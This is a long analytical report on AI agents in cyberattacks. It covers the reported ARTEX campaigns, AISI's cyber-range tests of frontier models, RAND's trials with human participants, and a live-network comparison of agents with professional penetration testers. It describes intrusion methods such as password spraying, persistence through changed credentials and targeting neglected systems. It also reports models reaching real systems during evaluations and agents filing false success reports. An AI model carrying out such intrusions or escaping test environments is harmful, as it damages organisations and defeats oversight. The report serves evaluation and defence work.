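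Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on 21 October, attributes the attack to Storm-0940, Microsoft's name for a hacking group aligned with the Chinese state and active since 2021. The group had been using ARTEX since at least September against hundreds of organisations around the world, including governments, arms makers, banks and law firms.

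Most of that targeting failed, but Greig reports that Microsoft found Storm-0940 had gained lasting privileged access to cloud systems at "many organizations". In several cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. These were its quicker successes, so a typical intrusion may have taken longer.

Kapko (2026) reports in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* that Storm-0940 tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations over four days ending on 14 October. Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, peaking at 2,900 a minute, and the campaign was unsuccessful. The next day the group targeted ConnectWise's customers, using AI agents and the same servers. ConnectWise shut down services on 17 October and began restoring them in phases four days later.

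The peak rate of 2,900 a minute became the best-known figure from the case, and many reports link it to the break-in through ConnectWise. Microsoft's own summary also does this by mentioning the rate and the ConnectWise customers in the same sentence. The more detailed breakdown places the peak in the failed password campaign, and is safer to rely on because it links the rate to particular dates, accounts and organisations.

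The peak also makes the campaign look more intense than it was, since 151,000 attempts over four days average about 26 a minute. Greig quotes Microsoft's finding that nearly 98% of the activity met a lockout response, meaning the system had already locked the account after earlier failures. Only about 3,000 attempts therefore tested a password, or around nine per account.

An ordinary program can send sign-in attempts at that rate, and a model probably did not consider each one separately. The agents' contribution is clearer after a successful sign-in. In some customers' systems, they explored the organisation's directory, changed application credentials to keep their access, and altered groups and privileged roles. A fixed script would have been more likely to fail at these tasks because customers set up their systems differently.

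Microsoft linked the attack to Storm-0940 because internet addresses that ConnectWise had made public matched addresses Microsoft had found in its own investigations. Anthropic had published no such traces of GTG-1002. Matching addresses are good evidence that the same operation carried out both sets of attacks, but weaker evidence of who ran it, since attackers can rent or share servers.

### Attempted sign-ins or access?

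Microsoft and the FBI both give a figure of more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants (customer organisations' separate areas) for the ConnectWise attack, but they describe what happened differently. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Ties Storm-0940 to Compromised ConnectWise Application Credentials* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* report that Microsoft found attempted sign-ins at these tenants. The FBI writes that the compromise "enabled access to" them.

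The number more likely counts attempted sign-ins than successful ones. The FBI cites the same source for it as for the three-hour figure, which came from Microsoft, so it is probably repeating Microsoft's count in looser language and has no separate evidence of access. Microsoft's summary may have encouraged the confusion by saying the group used ARTEX to "reach" the tenants. The FBI's wording is defensible only in that the stolen credentials could have opened tenants that still trusted the backup service.

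The number of actual victims is smaller than the number of targets and has not been published, so a headline that gives ConnectWise 2,250 victims is using the number of targets. Some of the attempted sign-ins succeeded, and in a smaller group of tenants the agents then explored or changed things. Kapko reports that Microsoft found such activity in multiple customers' systems but did not say how many customers were compromised. Microsoft cautioned that a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean the group read or stole any data.

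### Switzerland, Italy and the US intelligence system

Microsoft and other investigators soon reported attacks well beyond these two campaigns. Igor Tsyganskiy, an executive vice president at Microsoft, called the ConnectWise attack "one of many" in a wave that had begun in early October. In late November, several European governments described similar attacks, though they did not always name the tool.

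Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents that month, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, including two of the three against operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and drinking water. Those two caused no major disruption. The Swiss cybersecurity agency mentioned ARTEX and a similar harness, CyberStrikeAI, as examples of agents reachable over the internet, but did not identify either as the tool used in the five cases. The cases are therefore evidence that attacks by AI agents are spreading, but not necessarily that use of ARTEX is.

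Four of the five Swiss attacks succeeded, whereas Microsoft found that most of Storm-0940's targeting failed. The difference is probably due to how the cases were found. Microsoft can see failed sign-ins across its own services. The Swiss cases were reported voluntarily by small and medium-sized companies, which are much more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. Five cases are also too few to give a meaningful success rate.

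Italy's national incident response team reported observing campaigns in which agents broke into a large number of systems within a few hours. Its bulletin names the harnesses ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and DeepSeek Harness. The team says the agents adapt within seconds and that each action looks like normal traffic when viewed alone. The FBI describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy and likely to set off alerts. These observations are compatible because thousands of ordinary requests in an unusual order attract attention even when no single request would.

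ARTEX was the newest harness of its kind in Intezer's data and the most widely deployed. The Swiss agency reported that the number of AI attack tools freely reachable online had nearly doubled since October. Attackers have several alternatives, so blocking everything that carries ARTEX's name would not stop them for long.

The most prominent suspected victims are US intelligence agencies. On 24 November The New York Times reported a breach at the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, in an article that The Straits Times reprinted as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). The intruders entered a system that analyses publicly available material and exposed unclassified information. People familiar with the breach said that classified material was not at risk, and some of them believed the hackers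 had used ARTEX.

At that point investigators didn't know who was responsible. Two sources said early signs, including the use of ARTEX, pointed to China. The use of ARTEX is weak evidence, because by then anyone could obtain the tool and it had an English version.

US officials had become more confident by 4 December, when The New York Times returned to the story. They now thought that hackers tied to China were most likely behind the breach, according to a summary of the newspaper's findings in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026). Some officials and experts also thought it likely that China-linked hackers using ARTEX had got into the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a law enforcement database, and the Agriculture Department. The significance of the breaches remained unclear. A major newspaper has therefore reported the link to ARTEX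 from several sources, most of them anonymous, but the government has not published the evidence.

### What the agents added

These attacks exploited familiar weaknesses. The Hacker News reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found attackers using exposed passwords, default settings and badly configured systems. Attackers used stolen credentials to get into the systems of ConnectWise's customers, and guessing passwords in bulk is much older than language models. Techzine's *ARTEX* (2026) calls the tool an "extraordinarily ordinary" accomplice that should surprise nobody.

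Those who consider the agents important mostly accept this and point to speed and parallel work. Microsoft argues that agents can work at night and during holidays and try several routes into an organisation at once, which shortens the time between choosing a target and reaching the goal. The British agency also says that what has changed is the attacks' speed, persistence and low cost.

Running agents in parallel changes which weaknesses are worth an attacker's time. The FBI notes that ARTEX is good at finding and exploiting neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services, which get less attention from security teams than a company's main applications. If a large company has 200 such systems and each takes two hours to examine, one person would need ten working weeks, and few attackers would bother. Fifty agents could finish in eight hours, and the flaws they find don't have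 to be new or clever.

A faster attack leaves defenders less time to react. If an alert appears 20 minutes into an intrusion and the security team takes four hours to look at it, an intruder who needs three days is still at an early stage, but one who needs three hours finished an hour and twenty minutes before the team looked. Agents can also respond to the defence during an attack. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 operators' versions of ARTEX and found agents replacing blocked internet addresses within minutes, according to The Hacker News.

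Constantin reports that Joe Lin, chief executive of Twenty, a US company that builds offensive cyber tools, said attackers who move this fast give up stealth and depth. The password campaign before the ConnectWise attack fits that description, since almost all of its attempts targeted accounts that were already locked. The FBI also records cases in which security software on the victims' machines blocked attempts to reach the servers that control a network's accounts. An organisation with automatic defences and few neglected systems would lose much less to this kind of attack than one that relies on staff to read alerts in time.

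The evidence supports greater speed and scale more strongly than greater skill, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the agents. Skilled people can gain privileged access to a badly protected system within hours, and they could already attack many targets at once with ordinary scripts. Storm-0940 was active for about five years before ARTEX existed, so the most useful comparison would be between its intrusions before and after it adopted the tool.

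## Simulated networks: how far models get without human help

Accounts of real attacks rarely show how much the agents could have done alone, because people chose the targets, set up the harness and sometimes stepped in. Testers can find this out with a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks and defence. They give a model a goal and record how far it gets without help. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested successive models on increasingly difficult ranges.

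A range is supposed to isolate the model from real organisations, but the isolation sometimes fails. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026.

### How AISI measures an attack

AISI's simpler tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on expert-level exercises 73% of the time. Before April 2025, no model could complete any exercise at that level. But each exercise tests specific skills in isolation, while a real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines.

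AISI built a range called The Last Ones to test whether models can link those steps together. It simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in. The network lacks active defenders and the defensive software that companies often run, and the model isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm.

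Each run can use up to 100 million tokens. This limit covers everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning, according to the AISI paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The harness resends the history with every call, and those tokens count each time. If the history averages 80,000 tokens, 100 million tokens are enough for about 1,250 calls. The 2.5 million that AISI allows on its time-horizon tests would be enough for about 31.

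AISI scores a run by the number of steps completed, so an attack that stalls halfway still earns partial credit. AISI doesn't show the model this score, only whether it has reached the final goal. A model can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so AISI repeats the test. For its main results, it runs the test ten times at the full budget.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

By February 2026, the best run on The Last Ones had completed 22 of the 32 steps. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten runs. It averaged 22 steps, equal to the previous record for a single run. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

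Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three runs that finished, which account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed. The other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 usually completed.

Anthropic later gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. These samples are small. Even if both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45% chance of finishing each run, their totals over ten runs would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

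AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of improvement. It simulates an attack on an industrial site. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems and could not complete the range, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten runs.

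Both versions had the same name, and AISI warns that its estimates can change meaningfully with a later version of a model. A test result therefore applies to the version AISI tested, and a company can make that result out of date by updating the model without renaming it.

### Why more tokens buy more steps

Models completed more steps on The Last Ones when they could use more tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million. AISI found a similar pattern in its smaller exercises, where models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million.

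A larger call budget mainly lets an agent recover from mistakes. An agent limited to 31 calls has to choose a good route almost immediately, while one with 1,250 can follow a bad lead, notice that it isn't working and try something else. The online shop's coding agent recovered in this way when its first edit broke the December test.

The agent also has to use the extra calls well, and newer models are better at this. McFadyen and colleagues compared up to 12 models on seven sets of tests in software, mathematics, medicine and security. Newer models usually did better at large budgets, where they were more reliable and solved harder tasks. A low limit can therefore make old and new models look more alike than they are. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with the testing company Irregular, also concludes that evaluators need large budgets to understand what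 recent models can do.

How an agent spends its token budget also matters. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting tokens among several shorter attempts helped least on tasks where the agent's earlier actions change what it faces later. An intrusion is such a task, because a password found in the first hour may be useful in the tenth. This suggests that one long run is often a better use of tokens than many short ones, although the comparison did not include the security tests.

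Failing at 100 million tokens is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do a task. On these ranges a bad lead only uses up tokens, but on a monitored network it might also alert somebody. If each bad lead had a 2% chance of bringing in a defender who ends the attack, extra tokens would soon stop helping. An agent that followed 50 bad leads before finding its way through would escape notice about 36% of the time, and one that followed 200 would do so only about 2% of the time.

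### Zero Energy

AISI recognised in April 2026 that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that it could not use them to tell the best models apart. It then built harder ones in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design.

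Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the company's defences: three separate parts of the network for corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on the machines.

The models started on a machine connected to the network but had no account on the company's systems. AISI gave them a single objective, to gain administrator-level control of the research systems, and no further guidance.

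| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The $50 covers only the use of the model.

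Twelve successes in twelve runs could come from a model whose true success rate is as low as about 74%. Even that rate would be higher than the newer Mythos Preview's six in ten on The Last Ones, a much weaker network. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

AISI had built a route to the goal into its earlier ranges, so a model that searched carefully was bound to find something. It built no such route into Zero Energy, so the models had to find a way in that the builders didn't know about. This is much closer to what an attacker faces at a well-run company. The models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

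OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the threshold.

Zero Energy is evidence mainly for the second condition. Irregular's tests on real software and hardware are evidence on the first. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither model solved any in the highest category, which Irregular calls Elite.

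### How the limits affect the conclusion

Zero Energy had automated protection but no security operations centre, and neither people nor AI responded to the attack. The result shows that the models could get past preventive controls, but not whether they could do it without being caught. The median run took more than 15 hours, which would give an attentive security team plenty of time to notice the attack and cut off the machines involved.

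However, many organisations don't have staff on duty all the time. If a median GPT-6.2 Astra run began at 6 pm on a Friday, it would reach its goal at about 9:30 am on Saturday. A median GPT-6 Astra run would reach it soon after midday on Sunday. The lack of defenders in the simulation would be realistic for a company where nobody looks at alerts until Monday.

A mistake in the range's network settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The test is therefore more informative about an attacker who is already inside the network, perhaps through an infected laptop, than about one who has to get in from the internet.

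The mistake probably doesn't explain the models' success, though. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time, so the rest of the attack must have been difficult. Real networks also contain accidental errors, and this one remained after five months of work on a network that specialists were trying to secure.

AISI tested the models with OpenAI's safeguards off, so its results measure what the models can do rather than how far a member of the public would get with them. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test set of deliberate attempts to get prohibited cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This refusal rate doesn't directly give the chance of stopping a whole attack. An attack needs many requests, any of which might be refused or draw attention to the account, but a determined user can also try more than once.

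Safeguards also protect only until someone releases a similarly capable model without them. If open-weight models' lag of four to seven months also holds on hardened networks, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. This projection is rough because the lag was measured on easier tests and may not apply to a range as hard as Zero Energy.

The network was also less secure in some respects than a careful company's would have been in November 2026, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. A Windows feature that isolates stored login details was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines had no security updates from September or later. With the feature on and newer updates installed, the models might have needed more time or failed altogether.

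Zero Energy's small size and tidiness also make it harder to compare with real companies. The models did not have to deal with cloud identity services, which most organisations rely on. But the network had no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that accumulate in a large company, and attackers often depend on both.

AISI also says its test might understate the risk, because a better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could all improve the results. The tests are fairly strong evidence of the best models' technical ability, but much weaker evidence of how often attacks on monitored companies would succeed.

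### The NCSC's response

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published its results. Its post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warns that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The NCSC advised companies to reassess their risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours.

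A week earlier the agency's message had been less dramatic. It had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, but said the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

The two statements are about different models. The attacks since September mostly used public harnesses with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. AISI tested two of the strongest models available, with their safeguards off. The NCSC's December warning is therefore mostly about what attackers may soon be able to do, and it gives organisations some time to prepare.

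Zero Energy offers little evidence about whether the NCSC's advice would work. The models started with a connection to the network and could skip its outward-facing machines, so the test did not measure the benefit of exposing fewer systems. AISI also did not compare updated machines with outdated ones. The evidence for both measures comes more from real intrusions, such as the ARTEX attacks, in which agents were good at finding neglected systems.

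### RAND's trial of people with AI tools

AISI's ranges measure what a model can do alone, not how much it would help a person. AISI commissioned RAND, a non-profit research organisation, to study the latter. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

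Half of the participants could use AI tools and the rest could not. They ranged from novices to technical users, including some with a background in security. All of them attempted challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The challenges formed three complete attack chains of different difficulty. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because people who are already skilled or motivated can't choose to join the AI group.

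The trial generally found no statistically significant effect of AI access on whether people completed an attack chain. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and five points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either.

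The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Suppose 80 of the participants were novices, with 40 in each group, and about half completed the easiest chain. The difference between the groups would need to be about 22 percentage points to be statistically significant, so a real gain of 18 points could easily go undetected. The harder chains were even less informative about the effect of help because almost everyone failed them.

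AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. The researchers think it gave them some basic skills, motivation to continue, or both, and did less to improve their performance throughout the attack. If so, AI's main effect at that time may have been to bring in new attackers, with less benefit to experienced ones.

Refusals also reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people, about a fifth of the AI group, needed at least three follow-ups.

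The models in the trial are now old. Participants used chatbots from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the time RAND published the results in May 2026, Mythos Preview had already finished The Last Ones.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, RAND's Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) soon tested newer models on the same challenges, running Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they intervened only minimally, to deal with programs that had stopped responding. Participants in the trial almost always failed the harder challenges, despite having up to eight hours for them.

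This is a reversal, but the harness changed as well as the models. The people in the trial used chatbots and had to understand the advice and carry out each step themselves, while Claude Code could run commands and correct its own mistakes. The GTG-1002 spies were already using Claude Code to break into companies in September 2025, the month the trial began, so part of the difference probably comes from the harness. It is hard to say how much, because the spies were also far more skilled than RAND's novices.

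No novices took part in the second study, so the claim in its title is an inference from how little guidance the agents needed. The researchers also saw one model save time by using progress another model had left on a target, which would make some later successes easier than they look. Even so, a person who could install Claude Code in spring 2026 probably had more practical help with an attack than anyone in the trial. Like The Last Ones, the challenges had no active defenders, and the researchers recommend that future tests include people who can detect an attack and fight back.

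## AI agents and human testers on a live university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents and experienced professionals on the same working network, at Stanford University's computer science department. By contrast, AISI's ranges had no real users, and many of the volunteers in RAND's trial were novices. Ten professionals took part, along with six existing agents and two versions of ARTEMIS, a multi-agent harness the researchers built, which is unrelated to ARTEX. The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

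### Consent, scope and supervision

The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, five of them accessible only through a private connection. Human testers and agents used the same type of testing machine, the same list of permitted addresses and an account with a student's access rights.

An ethics board approved the study. The professionals agreed to have their screens recorded, and each received $2,000. The university's disclosure policy protected them legally as long as they avoided destructive actions. University IT staff worked with the researchers to fix every vulnerability before publication.

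The researchers supervised the agents closely, because a large scan can slow a service people depend on and a careless test can destroy data. A team member watched each agent throughout and could end its program, shut down its machine or cut its connection. A member of the IT staff monitored the network at the same time. No agent left the permitted scope.

The professionals had up to ten hours of active work, spread over four days. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten. In *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, Jones (2025) reports that, among the older agents, OpenAI's Codex stopped after 17 minutes and CyAgent, a research harness, finished in under two hours.

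### Scores and results

Each valid finding earned points for severity, from one for a piece of useful information to eight for a critical vulnerability. It also earned points for difficulty, based on how hard the weakness was to detect (*D*) and to exploit (*E*), each on a scale of one to ten. A tester received *D* + *E* difficulty points for exploiting the weakness, or *D* − 0.2*E* for only confirming that it existed.

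ARTEMIS, for example, reported a critical weakness in the department's name servers. The researchers rated the weakness 2 for detection and 8 for exploitation. It was worth 18 points if ARTEMIS exploited it and 8.4 if it didn't. Exploiting all nine of its valid findings would have given ARTEMIS 112 points. It scored 95.2, so it must have left at least two unexploited.

| Tester | Place | Submissions | Valid | Score |
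|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 2 | 11 | 9 (82%) | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 3 | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 6 (55%) | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 4 (57%) | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 4 (57%) | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 4 (80%) | 19.4 |

Codex beat two of the ten people, and both versions of CyAgent finished below all ten. The other three existing agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA, a research harness for testing websites, refused the task, so their results don't measure their skill. Incalmo, a harness for attacks across several machines, stalled during reconnaissance, but in the laboratory it reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated environments, according to *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026).

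ARTEMIS's second place depends partly on the scoring. It came third by number of valid findings, behind two people with 13 each. The scoring also deducted no points for false reports. A three-point penalty for each of ARTEMIS's two rejected submissions would have dropped it to third. The winner had the advantage of having studied the network from outside before receiving a testing machine.

### What the harness contributed

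ARTEMIS first breaks the goal into a long task list. A supervisor then hands the tasks to sub-agents, each with instructions written for its task. When the supervisor decides it has finished, the harness summarises the progress, clears the context window and starts a new session, which is how ARTEMIS kept going for 16 hours. A separate checking stage tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it.

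ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and just under three on average. If a scan turned up several promising machines, it could investigate them all immediately. By contrast, one of the best professional testers noticed a vulnerable directory server, put it aside for later and never went back to it.

Three of the entries that scored points used GPT-5, so the gaps between them come mainly from the harness. The model scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. On Cybench, a set of short capture-the-flag exercises, ARTEMIS did only slightly better than CyAgent with the same model (48.6% against 45.9%). Lin and colleagues conclude that their harness adds no security knowledge and helps mainly by keeping a long, complicated job organised.

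The choice of model mattered at least as much. The version that came second, which used Claude Sonnet 4 for its sub-agents and rotated five models through the supervisor's role, scored 42 points more than the GPT-5 version. Some of that gain may come from the rotation.

The benefit of the checking stage is less clear. With GPT-5, about the same share of submissions was valid in ARTEMIS as in Codex, which has no such stage. A checker that runs on the same model may be misled by the same evidence. The review of 111 studies that Markovic describes warns against letting one model both carry out an action and decide whether it worked.

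Specialised harnesses have since become less important, at least on small tasks. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, ran Codex on 104 website exercises and compared it with published results for two security harnesses. MAPTA solved 9.6 percentage points more than Codex when both used GPT-5, and PentestGPT V2 solved 5.2 points more when both used GPT-5.2. Codex's score rose from 67% with GPT-5 to 92% with GPT-5.5, a much larger gain than either harness provided.

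Longer attacks still seem to need some structure. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) built a harness of only 630 lines, with a planner that has long-term memory of the whole job and a fresh sub-agent for each task. With either Google's Gemini 3 Flash or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, it took over all three parts of a test network in three of five runs. A simpler coding harness without long-term memory broke in but failed to spread through the network.

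### Cost per hour and per finding

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost Lin and colleagues $944.07 for 16 hours, or $59 an hour. The version that came seventh cost $291.47 for the same time, or $18 an hour. The study became known for the lower figure, which was compared with $60 an hour for a professional, based on an average US salary of $125,034 a year.

The table below charges every tester for the ten hours that counted, assuming that ARTEMIS's costs accumulated evenly.

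| Tester | Cost per hour | Cost of ten hours | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | $18 | $182 | 6 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | $59 | $590 | 9 | $66 |
| Average professional | $60 | $600 | 6.9 | $87 |
| Best professional | $60 | $600 | 13 | $46 |

On these figures, both versions cost less per finding than the average professional, but only the GPT-5 version cost less than the best one. Its findings scored 53 points, though, while the average professional's scored 61.

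The calculation also leaves out the person who watched each agent. Paying that person $30 an hour would raise the cost per valid finding to $80 for the GPT-5 version and $99 for the other, which would be more expensive than the average professional. But a company that hires a tester will usually pay more than $60 an hour, because a salary doesn't include benefits, equipment or a consulting firm's profit.

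The same capability has since become cheaper. Happe and Cito paid an average of $1.75 an hour for Gemini 3 Flash and $21.35 for Claude Opus 4.7, and the two models took over the whole test network equally often. At the lower price, the supervisor's wages would make up nearly all the cost of a supervised test.

### False reports and graphical interfaces

The professionals made 71 submissions, of which 69 (97%) were valid, and one of the two rejected was a duplicate. ARTEMIS was much less reliable. In one case it reported logging in with a default password because the server returned a success response. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

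ARTEMIS also missed vulnerabilities because it had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could control a Windows computer through a web page that showed its screen. ARTEMIS struggled with the page, reported minor faults in the page's settings and moved on. Working through text helped it with an old server whose control page modern browsers refused to load. The professionals gave up on the server, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in with a text-based tool.

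The researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, including the Windows one. It found each of them at least once, which suggests that it often had the technical skill but didn't recognise what deserved attention.

False reports persist in 2026. Markovic writes that agents in the reviewed studies still mistake plausible output for proof of success, and lose track of passwords and connections between stages. But the gap in false reports between people and agents may be narrower than ARTEMIS's results suggest. In *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reviewers rejected 25.5% of the findings from people working with an AI agent and, going by the published averages, about 19% of those from people working alone. The rejected findings include true ones that duplicated another result.

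There is less evidence on graphical interfaces. In *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), an operator still had to describe the screen to the model for one of the two systems, an older design kept for comparison. Dhakal and colleagues think better browser tools could help with tasks that depend on a page's appearance, but did not test this. Agents that click and type have become common since ARTEMIS, so difficulty with graphical interfaces has probably shrunk more than the other weakness.

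### How much the design can support

Ten people and one scored run of each agent are too few to establish an exact ranking. Agents' results vary a lot between runs. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 of Dhakal and colleagues' exercises on each of two attempts, but it solved only 59 on both attempts. ARTEMIS could easily have ranked several places higher or lower on a second run.

ARTEMIS may also have benefited from what the researchers learned during the study. They designed a second version of the harness after comparing its approach with that of one of the strongest professionals on the same network. If this newer version was the one that placed second, its design drew on experience that none of the human testers had.

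The test was shorter than most penetration tests, which last one or two weeks. More time might have helped the human testers explore the network more deeply, because the best of them tended to build on a weakness once they had found it, while ARTEMIS usually reported it and moved on. But more time might also have helped ARTEMIS, which Jones reports was the only tester still submitting findings after eight and a half hours.

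The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. This probably favoured ARTEMIS, whose parallel scans would likely attract attention. The network also had many ordinary weaknesses, such as default passwords, and every professional found at least one critical vulnerability. Searching widely might be much less useful on a better-protected network.

The researchers had some stake in a striking result. Several worked for Gray Swan, which sells AI security services, and OpenAI helped fund the study with an unrestricted gift. However, the paper lists every submission and whether it was valid, so readers can check the totals, which they could not do with Anthropic's account of GTG-1002.

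The study is good evidence that agents built on 2025 models could find serious weaknesses in a real organisation's network, at about the level of a working professional. It also showed that tests with a poor harness can badly underestimate a model's ability. It is much weaker evidence that agents would generally place second against human testers, or that they would cost much less.

### Comparisons with newer models

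Nobody appears to have repeated the test on a live network with newer models. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports a marked improvement around November 2025, and the models in ARTEMIS predate it. The nearest later comparison is by Yu and colleagues, who gave 40 people eight hours on a simulated network. They matched the participants by experience into 20 pairs and let one member of each pair use Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They also ran the same agent alone once.

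The agent alone produced 22 valid findings and scored 76 points. People without AI averaged 5.6 findings and 26.75 points, while those with AI averaged 15.3 findings and 65.95 points. Yet someone working without AI got the highest individual score, 158. A professional also came first in the ARTEMIS study. In a set of team challenges reported in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026), AI-assisted teams were faster, but the top human team solved more.

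Yu and colleagues scored severity on the same point scale as Lin and colleagues. On severity alone, ARTEMIS scored 1.6 times the professionals' average, while the newer agent scored 2.8 times the average of people without AI. The larger ratio is consistent with rapid progress, but the people in the second study may have been less skilled, and the newer agent ran only once.

The newer agent also failed to get beyond the outer part of the network. Three of the 20 people working without AI reached the internal systems, compared with 13 of the 20 who used it. The agent working alone kept trying one website. A participant whose agent was stuck on the same site redirected it to another, which led to the internal systems. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes a different failure to set priorities, in which agents given a broad target jumped between leads while a human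 tester narrowed the search.

Not all current agents have this limit, since OpenAI's Astra models took control of Zero Energy's research systems without help. DeepSeek's model is much cheaper, and the FBI found that attackers most often used this kind of model with ARTEX. It is still unknown how the strongest models would compare with professionals on a live network.

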